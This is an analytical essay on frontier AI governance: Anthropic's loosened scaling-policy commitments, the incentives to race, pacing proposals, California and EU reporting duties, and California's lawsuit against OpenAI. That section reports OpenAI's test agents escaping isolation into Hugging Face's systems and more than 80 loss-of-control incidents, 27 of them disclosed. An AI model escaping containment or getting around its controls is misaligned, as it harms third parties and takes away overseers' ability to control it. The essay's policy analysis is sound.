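Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the protections its models need as they become more capable. On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model would have to meet. The new version no longer required protection against "sophisticated insiders", roughly employees who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that process model weights. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that this weakened the standard just before Anthropic had to comply with it.

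Anthropic treated the change as a matter of scope, which is defensible. Stopping a determined employee whose job requires access to the weights is much harder than stopping an outside criminal, and a developer that commits to doing both may be committing to more than it can deliver. But if Anthropic could not yet meet the original standard, the policy as first written would have required more work before the release.

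The timing alone is weak evidence that the launch date caused the change. Anthropic released a major model every 55 days on average in 2025, so a change made on a random day had about a one-in-seven chance of falling in the eight days before a launch. A better reason to suspect a link is that Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under this standard. No public document confirms the link.

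Axios reports that the February 2026 revision went further, rolling back Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause training powerful models if their abilities outran its capacity to control them. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, this "could result in a world that is less safe", because the careful developer would lose influence and careless ones would set the pace.

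The argument has some force, but it applies in almost any race, including the one for which Anthropic wrote the original promise, because a developer can nearly always point to a less careful rival. Lifland gives a related reason for outside control when discussing whether governments should be able to block models. He expects hard judgement calls whoever decides, but thinks outside control is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work accurately.

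Nine months later, Anthropic chose to delay a model even though it had dropped the commitment. But employees who want to slow a launch can no longer point to a rule that requires it, so they have to persuade the people in charge each time.

Anthropic (2026) lists three further versions of the policy, which took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Revisions can be justified, since a policy written for older models may no longer make sense. Anthropic publishes each version with its changes marked, and has a procedure for staff to report violations without retaliation. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) also archives safety goals it has completed or substantially changed. These records let critics quickly see when a promise has been weakened, but can't stop the company from weakening it. A stronger rule would delay any loosening until after the next launch, so that no team could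 benefit from relaxing a standard it was about to miss.

### Why one company hesitates to wait

Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 100, and each can either launch now or wait for more checks. They split the market evenly if they do the same thing, but a developer that launches alone takes 70. Each unchecked launch also costs both developers 15, because an accident would damage trust in the whole industry. The numbers are illustrative.

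| | B waits | B launches now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 50, B 50 | A 15, B 55 |
| A launches now | A 55, B 15 | A 20, B 20 |

A and B each earn 5 more by launching, whatever the other does, so both launch and earn 20 each. They would have earned 50 each if both had waited.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models supports this, with a new record every 44 days on average. A developer that delays a release by six weeks therefore loses roughly the time that an average model holds the record.

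However, the penalty for waiting may be smaller than developers fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading in a newly listed company proves little, but investors evidently didn't panic. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that good practices help Anthropic recruit, and that rivals become more interested in copying those practices once candidates cite them as a reason for turning the rivals down.

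Pausing a release for weeks or months can give rivals a useful lead. But competition is a poor excuse for skipping checks that take minutes, because no rival gains such a lead while Anthropic inspects a package or Irregular tries to open a web page from a test machine.

### Proposals for coordination and the antitrust objection

If every developer had to wait, none would fall behind by waiting. In July 2026 employees of the leading developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,386 signatories. They described intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down but did not say when anyone should use it.

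Amodei's November essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a much more capable model to improve later ones. The government could also block a model's release, or its training and use inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers this kind of pause to limiting computing power for research, because it rewards companies for building safer technology.

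Lifland supports the evaluators and the waiting period but prefers limits on computing. He also thinks the United States would need an agreement with China, since the American lead is much shorter than the years of slowdown he considers necessary. Amodei rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Companies that agree on a release schedule among themselves risk breaking American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. A promise to release products later looks much like a promise to sell fewer of them. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026)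 concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

The objection is much weaker for most of the errors that led to the leaks and test incidents, because developers can share incident descriptions or a common test for sealed networks without discussing prices or launch dates. A law that imposed the same waiting period on all developers would also avoid the objection, since they would be following a rule rather than making an agreement with each other.

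### Reporting duties in California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Act defines these incidents narrowly, as harm from a catastrophic risk, or theft of model weights or loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

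Neither the exposure of Claude Code's source code nor the open website storage would qualify. The Hugging Face intrusion is harder to classify because nobody was hurt and it began in a hacking test.

The same law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer may still loosen its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

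In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. This duty took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce it began a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, including five days for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is doubtful whether it covers a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Both laws apply more clearly to launches and serious harm than to a wrong setting in a test.

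### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September 2026, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on state public nuisance law.

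The central allegation in California's lawsuit against OpenAI is that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public, according to the Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Attorney General Bonta wrote in a newsletter that the company "put growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but disclosed only 27.

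The court has not ruled on the state's claims. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models escaped their isolation and entered Hugging Face's systems, and that early signals should have led to a faster response, but it disputes how the state presents the case. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major developer has identified, and he pointed to the reports and safeguards published since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

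*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Warnings from OpenAI's employees and the misuse that responders saw in June support that claim. In OpenAI's favour, neither it nor the software's maker knew about the flaw through which the models escaped after the July repair. A court may have to decide whether OpenAI needed to foresee that particular flaw or only that its models would keep looking for one.

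The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation per defendant, the total would be $400,000, which OpenAI earned in about five minutes at its August run rate. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, so the total could be far larger. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. A binding order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more than a small penalty, and the case may reveal documents showing who approved the July restart and why.

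Customers can act sooner than a court. OpenAI dropped Mixpanel after Mixpanel's 2025 breach, and Meta suspended its work with Mercor. Businesses that buy from OpenAI or Anthropic could use the same leverage to ask for prompt notice of incidents, proof that certain checks ran, and the right to leave if the developer fails to provide them. A large customer could refuse to renew without these terms, which would give the developer's sales team its own reason to support delaying a release.
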